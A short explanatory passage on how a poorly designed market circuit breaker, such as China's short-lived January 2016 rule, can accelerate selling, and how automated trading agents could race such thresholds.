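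A badly designed circuit breaker can also speed up the selling. China introduced one in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after 7%. On its fourth day, trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Trading agents could do the same within seconds if they knew the threshold.
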